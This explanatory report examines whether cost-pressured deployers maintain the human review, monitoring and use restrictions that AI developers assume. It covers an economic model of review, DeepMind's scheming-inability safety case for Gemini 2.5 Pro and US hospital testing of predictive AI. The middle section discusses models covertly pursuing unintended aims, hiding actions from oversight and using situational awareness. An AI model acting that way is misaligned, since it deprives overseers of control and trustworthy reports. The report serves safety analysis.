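# Whether cost-pressured deployers keep the safeguards AI developers assume

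## What developers assume deployers will do, and what it costs

Usually, a developer builds an AI model or product and supplies it to a deployer, such as a hospital, insurer, social media platform or software company, which puts it to use. Developers often defend releasing a system by saying that the deployer will check its outputs, monitor its performance or keep it away from certain tasks. The deployer pays for these precautions and can save money by doing less. The system's safety therefore depends partly on whether deployers under cost pressure keep the precautions up, so testing the model alone can't settle whether the system is safe.

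The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes the same distinction. Article 3 calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in private, non-professional use. One organisation can be both, as when a platform builds and uses its own moderation model.

Developers can set out their full reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.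 The scope lists the conditions under which the rest of the case holds, including assumptions about how people will use the system and how well the safeguards work. In the paper's sketch of a case for a general-purpose model, an AI assistant flags suspected breaches of the usage policy (the developer's contractual rules for customers) to a member of staff, so the argument no longer describes the running system if nobody reads the flags.

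Such a condition is an assumption of use when the deployer is responsible for meeting it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor, gives the example of car makers, who assume that people will drive in climates fit for human life. They do not build every car for an Arctic winter, because that would cost far too much for the sake of very few drivers. AI deployers have a much stronger incentive to depart from what the developer assumes than drivers do, since hardly any driver profits from taking an ordinary car to the Arctic, while a deployer saves money whenever it skips checking.

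It is hard for a developer to make a product safe under every possible use. Car engineering has a procedure that lets a supplier analyse a part without knowing the vehicle it will go into, but McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, found it hard to apply even to an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the back only, and covering all the arrangements took more work than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose language model can end up in far more places than a motor can, so developers make assumptions about the deployer. The most common is that a person will be watching. Habli and colleagues observe that partial automation of tasks such as diagnosis and driving has often relied on human oversight as a central protection.

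### Three safeguards and who pays for them

Human review means a person checks an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. The deployer pays for the staff time for as long as the system runs. Most of the benefit goes to the person the output concerns, such as a patient or an insurance claimant. The deployer benefits only to the extent that review prevents errors that would cause it complaints, rework, lawsuits or lost customers.

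Monitoring means continuing to measure how a system performs after it goes into use. It often starts from a local evaluation, in which the deployer tests the system on its own data and population. The deployer has to keep logs, pay someone to analyse them, and find out which outputs were wrong. The last step is usually the most expensive. The benefits come late and spread widely. If the deployer reports a fault, the developer can fix it for every other customer, even though none of them helped find it.

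A use restriction bars the system from certain tasks, users or settings. It costs the deployer the savings or sales it could have made by using a tool it already has. This cost appears in no budget, so if the deployer quietly drops the restriction, outsiders won't find a budget cut that reveals it. The restriction benefits the people on whom the system would otherwise have been used badly, as well as the developer, whose name is on the product.

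The AI Act makes this division of labour explicit for the systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* lets the provider either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. *Article 26* of the same text requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so they largely decide how many reviewers to assign and how many minutes each decision gets. In practice, the work may pass from deployers to users. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on individual users, who are told to double-check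 but have very few means of doing it.

Review that does take place can still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 14 names this bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this focus on providers too narrow, because the bias also arises from the context in which people work, much of which the deployer controls.

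Nominal review exists on paper, but the reviewers have too little time, skill or authority to catch errors. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, for example, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to overrule it, but according to the European Union briefing they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An organisation in this position can truthfully report that a human reviews every decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when software teams require human approval for large volumes of machine-written code, an outsider cannot tell from the volume how thorough the review was or whether it ever changed a decision.

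### A simple model of review

The illustrative model below uses round numbers to show how much review a deployer would buy if it cared only about its own costs. It isn't meant to describe any real organisation.

A deployer uses an AI system to produce N outputs, and a share e of them are wrong. Reviewers spend t minutes on each output, at w dollars a minute, and catch a share 1 − exp(−t/τ) of the errors. The constant τ (tau) is the number of minutes per output it takes to catch about 63% of the remaining errors, so a larger τ means errors are slower to find. A missed error is one that passes review and takes effect. Each missed error does H dollars of harm, of which the deployer bears a share s and other people bear the rest.

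In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) call the detection curve a commonly used form and connect its diminishing returns to the theory of random search. In some early visual search experiments reviewed by Lin (1991), the time people took to spot a target fit an exponential distribution well.

The deployer chooses t to make its own total bill as small as possible:

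N × [w·t + e·exp(−t/τ)·s·H]

The first term is the wage bill and the second is the deployer's share of the harm. One more minute per output costs w and saves e·s·H·exp(−t/τ)/τ. The saving shrinks as t grows, since the easy errors have already gone, and the deployer stops when it no longer covers the wage. That point is

exp(−t/τ) = w·τ / (e·s·H)

The left side is the share of errors that get through. If the right side is 1 or more, even the first minute of review costs at least as much as it saves, so the deployer does none.

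Suppose 10,000 outputs have an error rate of 2%, which gives 200 errors. Suppose also that a reviewer costs $1 a minute, τ is 2 minutes, and each missed error causes $1,000 of harm.

| Case | Minutes per output | Review bill (dollars) | Missed errors | Deployer's loss from them (dollars) | Others' loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer bears all the harm (s = 1) | 4.6 | 46,100 | 20 | 20,000 | 0 |
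| Deployer bears a quarter (s = 0.25) | 1.8 | 18,300 | 80 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Deployer bears a tenth (s = 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 200 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| A quarter, with a cap of 1 minute | 1.0 | 10,000 | 121 | 30,300 | 91,000 |
| A quarter, with the AI's error rate halved to 1% | 0.45 | 4,500 | 80 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

The outcome in the first three rows depends mostly on s, the share of the damage that the deployer pays for. Liability law and regulation can raise that share. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect economy-wide pressure in the opposite direction. The cost of automating a task is falling fast, while the cost of verifying the result remains tied to human time, so it becomes rational for a firm to deploy without verification while others carry the risk.

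In the fifth column, the deployer loses $20,000 to missed errors in each of the first three rows. A finance director who watched only that figure would notice no difference between careful review and none, even though the loss to everyone else rises from nothing to $180,000.

The budget cap in the fourth row saves the deployer about $8,300 on reviewers but adds about $10,300 in losses, so it is a mistake even on purely financial grounds. Organisations can still make that mistake, for instance when one department pays the reviewers and another settles the claims.

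The last row is the surprising one. Halving the AI's error rate leaves the number of missed errors exactly where it was. To see why, multiply the share of errors that get through by the number of errors, N·e. The e cancels, and

missed errors = N·w·τ / (s·H)

for as long as the deployer does any review at all. With half as many errors to find, a minute of reading is worth half as much, so the deployer cuts review from 1.8 minutes to 27 seconds. It used to catch 120 errors out of 200 and now catches 20 out of 100. The whole improvement in the AI has gone into a smaller wage bill. Only when the error rate drops below 0.8%, where the deployer gives up reviewing altogether, does a better AI begin to mean fewer missed errors.

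A developer could easily get this wrong in a safety case. Suppose it sees that reviewers catch 60% of errors, then ships a model with half the error rate and assumes reviewers will still catch 60%. For every 100 errors the new model makes, the developer would expect reviewers to miss 40, but they will miss 80.

### What the result rests on

The exact cancellation depends on the exponential curve. Huang and colleagues also use a curve in which the share of errors caught is 1 − 1/(1 + αt). If α is set at 0.5, so that review starts out as productive as under the exponential curve, the deployer who bears a quarter of the harm misses 126 errors at an error rate of 2% and 89 at 1%. Halving the error rate therefore reduces missed errors by 29%, less than the 50% one might hope for.

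The model also holds τ constant as errors become rarer, which is probably too optimistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes are very harmful, notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so checking highly accurate output can cost more. If τ rose from 2 minutes to 2.4 when the error rate halved, the deployer in the example would miss 96 errors, more than it missed with the less accurate AI. The paper also questions the assumption that N is fixed. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

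Another assumption is that the deployer knows e and τ and adjusts t whenever they change, but many will not. Where a rule or habit fixes review at one minute per output, halving the error rate does halve the missed errors, from 121 to 61. This is a reason for safety cases to specify a minimum amount of review instead of leaving the deployer to calculate it, although a fixed minute can also be wasted.

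The model also assumes that the deployer can buy attention by the minute, but a deployer can actually buy only a reviewer's presence. This simplification may matter more than the others. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers decide how hard to check by weighing their own effort against their own stakes, which differ from the institution's. Some workers then stop checking even without any psychological bias, and a small difference in skill at spotting errors can be enough to move a person from checking the AI's work to passing it on unchecked.

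Paying reviewers for accuracy does not easily fix this. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred outputs, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, so a bonus for correct answers barely rewards checking. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that under simple schemes like this, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes slow the growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Their work builds on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to Wharton's summary of that research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation may rationally respond by relying on the AI alone, delaying its adoption or even preferring a less reliable one. Some experimental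 evidence supports the underlying worry that people check a better AI less carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters review résumés with AI help, and those with the weaker AI were less inclined to accept its pick automatically.

As a solution, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small fraction of the tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. The reward for checking carefully then depends on how often the employer plants errors, whatever the AI's own error rate, and the cost stays finite. The deployer would still have to want careful checking enough to pay for it.

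### Judging a case

A deployer can therefore review less without failing, as long as missed errors stay within what the developer assumed. Suppose a safety case tolerates 100 missed errors in 10,000 outputs. The deployer who cuts review to 27 seconds after the AI improves misses 80, which is within the limit. At an error rate of 0.5%, a deployer could review nothing and miss only 50. But the deployer who bears a tenth of the harm and reviews nothing at an error rate of 2% misses 200, twice the limit. To check whether a deployer is within the limit, the developer must have written it down and the deployer must count missed errors, and either may not have done so.

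Four questions make it possible to compare a hospital with an insurer or a platform:

1. What safeguard did the developer assume, and in which document?
2. What did the deployer actually do?
3. What evidence ties any gap between the two to cost?
4. What followed, for the people affected and for the deployer?

The third is the hardest. A reviewer might approve an AI's recommendation after twenty seconds because the deployer's targets allow no more time, or because the reviewer is tired, trusts the system too much, or lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong with the recommendation. The AI may also be better at the task than the reviewer, in which case a quick approval is the right decision. The log shows the same short interval and click in every case.

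It is especially hard to tell whether people defer to an AI to save effort or because they trust it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who accepts the AI's advice whenever its chance of being right is at least their own chance minus an allowance for the effort of working the problem out. That person can defer to an AI they know is less likely to be right, because overriding it isn't worth the effort. An observer would probably call that misplaced trust.

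Reviewers can become fatigued and lose skills even when nobody cuts a budget. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve so many requests from AI agents that they stop reading them, and collect evidence that long reliance on automation erodes the abilities oversight needs. But deployers have to pay for manageable workloads, rest and training, so a reviewer may be exhausted or untrained because someone saved money on these earlier. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, staff processed many notices without proper review. The European Union briefing connects this to internal policies and performance targets that put the volume of notices ahead of their accuracy. That is good evidence of pressure for throughput, which is close to cost pressure but not quite the same.

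Review can make an output worse when the AI outperforms its reviewer. The simple model assumes this never happens, so its comparison no longer holds in such cases. In the experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate, yet some overrode them with answers that were right only about 25% of the time. More review of that kind would have produced more errors. The underlying difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983, is that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work.

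Some evidence can help explain why review fell. A budget, staffing ratio, productivity target or payment term that predates the drop is substantial evidence that cost pressure caused it, particularly if the AI and the mix of cases stayed the same. If reviewers start catching planted errors once they are offered a bonus, they had the skill but lacked the time or the reason to use it. Comparing the reviewers' unaided accuracy with the AI's would show whether their review was worth having. Outsiders can seldom run such tests, though, and usually have to rely on documents and dates. A contract that rewards the deployer for reviewing less establishes a motive, but doesn't show that the deployer acted on it.

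## Google DeepMind's safety case and the customer who lacks its oversight

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument relies on oversight by the company that runs the model. In this case Google was both developer and deployer, but it also sells its models to other companies, which don't get Google's oversight with the models.

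### Where the assumption sits

The safety case has two branches. One describes what a scheming model would need in order to do severe harm, and the other uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the reasoning, which comes down to five steps:

1. Ordinary company oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm.
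2. AI systems inside the company will face oversight that is at least as strong and works at least as well.
3. A scheming model would therefore need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how people oversee it, and the ability to use that knowledge.
4. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these two abilities.
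5. So it could not cause severe harm, even if its aims were bad.

The tests apply only to step 4. Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the company, and if they are false, good test results are much weaker evidence of safety, because a model doesn't need stealth to cause harm when nobody is checking. Results that could support a claim of safety at a company with careful review could therefore leave the question open at one where review is nominal.

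McDermid and colleagues describe two kinds of safety argument. An inability argument is that a model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, and a control argument is that the measures around the model prevent them. Phuong and colleagues presented an inability argument, but steps 1 and 2 belong to a control argument. A model still has its inability when a customer buys it, but the customer has to build the controls.

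### Oversight without operating details

The review team's six members each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses.

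The reviewers found that the safety case described oversight only in general terms. It did not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly someone can step in, how concerns reach a more senior person or how to shut the system down. It also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant the laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without these details, outsiders can't check that the oversight exists, and customers can't reproduce it.

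The reviewers also doubted that ordinary oversight is as good as step 1 implies. The safety case cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but they found only a short paragraph on how well oversight has historically worked on employees. In response, they pointed to accidents that ordinary oversight had failed to prevent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. These were accidents, not sabotage, and Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, ordinary checks missed the CrowdStrike fault even though nobody was hiding it, which casts doubt on the idea that only exceptional stealth can evade them.

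Step 2 looks even weaker. The reviewers argue that AI systems may produce more than people can realistically review, and that review capacity is unlikely to grow as fast. Suppose a firm's engineers submit 100 code changes a week and each takes 30 minutes to review, for a total of 50 hours. If an AI agent raises the number to 500 and the firm still pays for 50 hours of review, the time spent on each change falls by 80%, to six minutes.

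The reviewers did not measure how much review happens at Google, so their argument gives reason for doubt but is not evidence that oversight there has slipped. But the safety case lists economic incentives to reduce oversight among the reasons it might fail. So Google DeepMind knew about the cost pressure, and the reviewers found no organisational commitment to resist it in the safety case.

Google may never have meant the argument to justify a deployment decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public document describing the model, cites it, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had informed the release or was exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was research. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, lends some support to the view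 that it was research, because it describes the capability levels for misalignment risk as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". The same month, Google DeepMind (2025) said it conducts safety case reviews before external launches, but only when a model reaches the relevant capability levels.

The April 2026 update to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds a level for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches this level, Google assesses the risk remaining after safeguards before it releases the model externally or uses it internally in high-risk ways. Google reserves full safety cases for a higher tier of "critical" capabilities. Google itself applies the safeguards the framework mentions, such as safety training and monitoring.

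### RobotCorp tries to reuse the case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented a customer to find out what one could do with the DeepMind safety case. The trial has the same lead authors as the external review, so it is not an independent check on the review's conclusions.

The fictional firm, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software faster and more cheaply. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and the decision-maker. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for human-written code, so the team looked only at what the agent would add. Firms in safety-critical industries commonly build their safety case on a component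 supplier's, and RobotCorp tries to do the same with DeepMind's.

It failed for three reasons. One was that DeepMind had written about use inside Google, where it could make assumptions about oversight. As Barrett and colleagues put it, a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment".

Another difference was the size of the harm. Phuong and colleagues had left "severe harm" undefined, so the external reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, a hundredth of that sum, and it considered even one death unacceptable. An argument that rules out billion-dollar disasters doesn't show that RobotCorp will avoid a $50 million recall or a robot killing one worker.

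The remaining reason was that RobotCorp's team could not resolve several objections, some from DeepMind and some from the reviewers.

Even a sound argument from DeepMind would have covered only scheming, so RobotCorp would have needed other ways to deal with human malice and mistakes. The team set a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm from three months' use of the agent. They allotted half of that allowance to human malice, a quarter to mistakes involving neither malice nor scheming, and a quarter to scheming. They had no derivation for the target itself.

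At first they carried over DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, but they later withdrew it because no measurement could contradict it. They proposed instead to plant harmful changes among the code and count the share that RobotCorp's checks stop before the code enters the product, while keeping false alarms to a tolerable level. Yin and colleagues suggested planted errors as a way to pay reviewers for careful work, whereas RobotCorp would use them to find out whether its whole system of checks was good enough.

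The team's plan also spelled out what RobotCorp would have to do:

- Check every change, not a sample.
- Have two people review any change that affects safety, and never rely on the engineer who prompted the agent.
- Withhold the agent's own explanation of a change from reviewers on their first reading.
- Repeat the tests whenever the model, its supporting software or its permissions change, and let the agent only propose code until it passes.
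- Build physical limits into the robots that no software can override.

DeepMind's safety case had dealt with all of this by assuming ordinary company oversight. RobotCorp would have to pay for each item, and the team did not calculate the cost. They acknowledged that a real decision would have to weigh the cost of the controls and the evidence against the expected productivity gain. The trial therefore can't show whether a firm that buys an agent to save money would spend enough of the savings on oversight.

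The team began by asking whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use across RobotCorp. They narrowed this to a coding agent for the product development team, and finally to whether the head of product development should fund more work on controls and evidence, leaving any decision to deploy for later. Barrett and colleagues count this as a success for their method, which is meant to make decision-makers show that they understand a system before approving it. But the participants had no product deadline and no money at stake, and a real firm at the same point might have deployed the agent anyway.

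### Writing the conditions down

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply "safety application conditions" with their models. These would state the assumptions under which a safety claim holds and the duties it places on customers who build the model into their own systems. Each customer would then show in its own safety case that it meets each condition, or change its system until it does.

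The idea comes from older industries. A component that complies with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes with a safety manual. The procedure that McDermid and colleagues tried on an electric motor is based on ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard under which suppliers state their assumptions of use. The term "safety application conditions" comes from the railway standard EN 50129. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to describe how a model can fail and to tie published test results to a specific configuration, so customers know when an update has made the results out of date.

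For a coding agent, a condition might require two people to review every safety-relevant change and the customer's checks to stop, say, 95% of planted faults. Unlike an assumption of ordinary oversight, such a condition would let a customer work out its cost before buying and an auditor test whether it was met. A manager who later halved the number of reviewers would also know which promise the cut might break.

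As with the motor, the main difficulty is that customers vary. A developer writing for hospitals, banks and robot makers at once might write conditions too general to test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), however, argues that developers can build safety cases from modules that work across systems and contexts, replacing only the specific claims and the evidence. RobotCorp's experience suggests that replacing the evidence takes most of the effort.

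Dividing the safety case into modules would still help with the problem in DeepMind's argument. McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case that separates claims about a general-purpose model from claims about the wider system, including human oversight. If DeepMind had used this layout, steps 1 and 2 would have been in the system module, and a customer could have seen at once that it had to supply its own versions of those steps.

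Written conditions could also protect the developer more than the public. A developer could list precautions that it knows few customers will pay for, then blame the customer when something goes wrong. Whether customers comply depends on contracts, audits and the law.

A safety argument that didn't depend on assumptions about oversight would avoid these problems. Barrett and colleagues say that a genuine inability argument would be very useful to customers, but they expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models. An argument that a model is safe in any setting because its aims are good would be equally useful, but they know of none.

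### What developers tell customers now

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues reported that frontier developers did not supply safety cases for customers to build on. Some developers have instead taken on more of the safeguards themselves.

The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, looking for misaligned behaviour. The monitoring system is similar to the one OpenAI uses internally and comes "with significant compute cost". This is close to selling the oversight along with the model. A customer can't save money by cutting monitoring that OpenAI runs, although OpenAI now has its own financial reason to cut it.

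The overview names no safeguards that customers must maintain, but customers still need some. Monitoring for misaligned behaviour does not replace checking that a robot's software is correct, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Anthropic does something similar with use restrictions. It released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. Anthropic therefore enforces the restrictions itself for most customers, but has to rely more on the conduct of the vetted organisations.

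Google's model cards give customers more information than instruction. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind hopes that details of the training data and intended uses will help others build responsible applications. Its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card recommends the model for coding, agentic workflows and business processes lasting several weeks. The card warns that the model may hallucinate, or state false things as fact, and refers readers to an earlier card for acceptable uses. A buyer in RobotCorp's position would learn from these passages that the model suits coding and can make mistakes, but not how much review Google expects the code to get. Usage policies also bind customers, but as contracts rather than as safety arguments.

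Google (2026) describes separate launch reviews for its frontier models and for the applications it develops with them. An outside company that builds on Gemini has to arrange the application review itself.

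## US hospitals: local testing and monitoring of AI

Many American hospitals are in the position RobotCorp was in on paper. They buy prediction models that estimate, for example, a patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or missing an appointment. The developer has tested the model on patients elsewhere, and the hospital has to find out whether it works on its own patients.

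Experts generally assume that hospitals will test and monitor AI locally. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* reports that clinicians, developers and federal officials who met in November 2022 agreed that hospitals should test even products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, warns buyers that permission to sell a product is not enough evidence that it is safe in their setting. The evidence behind a cleared product can be limited. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

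Federal rules have dealt more with what developers must disclose, leaving hospitals to evaluate AI tools themselves. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, a 2024 rule required developers of certified health software to give users the information they need for that evaluation.

### Why a tested model can fail somewhere else

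*Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most prediction failures in healthcare AI to differences between the patients in the developer's tests and the patients in the hospital. Its example is a sepsis model from Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals. When outside researchers tested the model, its AUROC was 0.63, far below the advertised figure. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

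A model that separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every hospital is still less useful where the illness is rarer. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who will develop sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it flags 80 of them and 90 others, so 47% of its alerts are right. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 develop it, the model flags 16 of them and 98 others, so 14% of its alerts are right and nurses would have good reason to start ignoring the alerts.

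A model can also become less accurate while staying at the same hospital. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that predicts death and prompts cancer doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with their patients. During the pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that measured the decline, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Even a routine change, such as a new laboratory supplier, can have a similar effect because it changes the data that go into the model.

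Local checks can also reveal harm that an accuracy score would miss. At the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians examined a scheduling tool in their electronic health record that predicted missed appointments from characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The tool double-booked the slots of patients it predicted would miss their appointments, so if both patients came, they had less time with a clinician. Instead of double-booking, the health system chose to offer likely no-shows flexible times, video visits and help with transport or childcare.

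### What the work consists of

Recent guidance describes roughly the same sequence for most kinds of clinical AI:

1. Clinicians and managers write down which patients the model is for, what benefit they expect, which failures they would not accept and when staff should not use it.
2. Data analysts run the model on the hospital's past records and compare its predictions with what happened, both overall and for separate groups of patients.
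3. The hospital runs the model in "silent mode", on live data but with the results hidden from clinicians. The analysts count how many alerts it would have raised and how many would have been false.
4. A few wards or clinics try it out, and clinicians report where they disagree with it.
5. Once the model is in general use, analysts keep measuring it, and someone has the authority to suspend it or go back to an earlier version.

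*Evaluation and Monitoring* notes that silent mode sometimes gives substantially different results from the earlier study on past records, since live records can be messier. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking more than overall accuracy after launch, because a model can hold up on average while getting worse for one group of patients or one generation of equipment. The measures it lists include how often clinicians override the model and whether its risk estimates are calibrated, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk go on to have the event.

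The work therefore needs clinicians, data analysts and managers, as well as engineers to connect the systems. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes AI deployments at six hospitals, including the Montreal Heart Institute in Canada. There, a model that estimates how well the heart pumps first ran in silent mode, then had its results displayed to clinicians, and then moved to monitored use. The deployment team concluded that the main constraint was infrastructure, not model accuracy. They needed systems to send scans to the models, show doctors the results, collect feedback and record which version was running.

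Monitoring is also difficult for reasons that money alone won't fix. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert can look like a false alarm in the records. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists several unresolved research questions, including which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a model when outcomes are delayed or rare.

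### What hospitals report

The best national figures come from a yearly technology survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA). The AHA sends it to hospital chief executives and asks that the most knowledgeable person fill it in. In 2023, 2,547 hospitals (58%) responded. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2,425 of them in *Health Affairs*. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% used predictive models, and that 61% of those users tested accuracy on their own data and 44% tested for bias.

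For 2024, ONC, the federal office for health information technology, puts use at 71%. Its brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, reports that 82% of users tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% tested for bias and 79% monitored models after launch. The shares are lower for hospitals that did so for all or most of their models:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
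|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100–399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
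| Leading EHR supplier | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other EHR suppliers | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The widest gaps in testing and monitoring are by ownership and system membership rather than hospital size. On bias testing and monitoring, the widest gap is between for-profit and government-owned hospitals. On accuracy testing, it is between independent hospitals and members of larger systems, and this gap grew between 2023 and 2024. The share testing accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independents. The fall could easily be noise, since only about 170 of the independent hospitals in the survey used predictive AI.

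The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. The AHA asked whether hospitals had evaluated models using data from "your hospital or health system". A rural hospital in a large system could truthfully say yes if the system had tested the model on patients in a distant city, but an independent hospital has no parent system to test for it.

ONC doesn't break the testing rates down by who built the model. Nong's team found that in 2023, hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to test locally. Among users in 2024, 80% had models from their EHR supplier, 52% had models from another company and 50% had built some of their own. Many used more than one source.

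Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* to see how hospitals combine the checks. Among hospitals with predictive models, 47% ran all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% ran none of the three that widely. Most hospitals therefore ran either all of the checks widely or none of them, a split that the average monitoring rate of 58% doesn't show.

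Hospitals reported all these figures themselves. A single test on a few hundred old records counts the same as the work of a permanent team, so some of the evaluation may be as nominal as the review in Polish job centres. Between 15% and 21% of hospitals answered "don't know", depending on the check, which is worrying because the person answering was meant to know. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told an agency panel that he did not believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. If he was even roughly right, many hospitals are counting much weaker checks as evaluation.

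Pew's survey on medical imaging dates from 2022 and is much smaller, but it asked about the checks in more detail. Of 491 respondents, 44% used AI imaging tools. Among hospitals with FDA-cleared tools, 26% tested all of them on images from their own patients, 21% tested none, and 24% weren't sure. After launch, 31% monitored at set intervals, 34% monitored periodically or when a problem came up, and 23% did not monitor at all. Waiting for a problem to come up is a poor way to catch a slow decline like the one at Penn, where the failure was that prompts never appeared.

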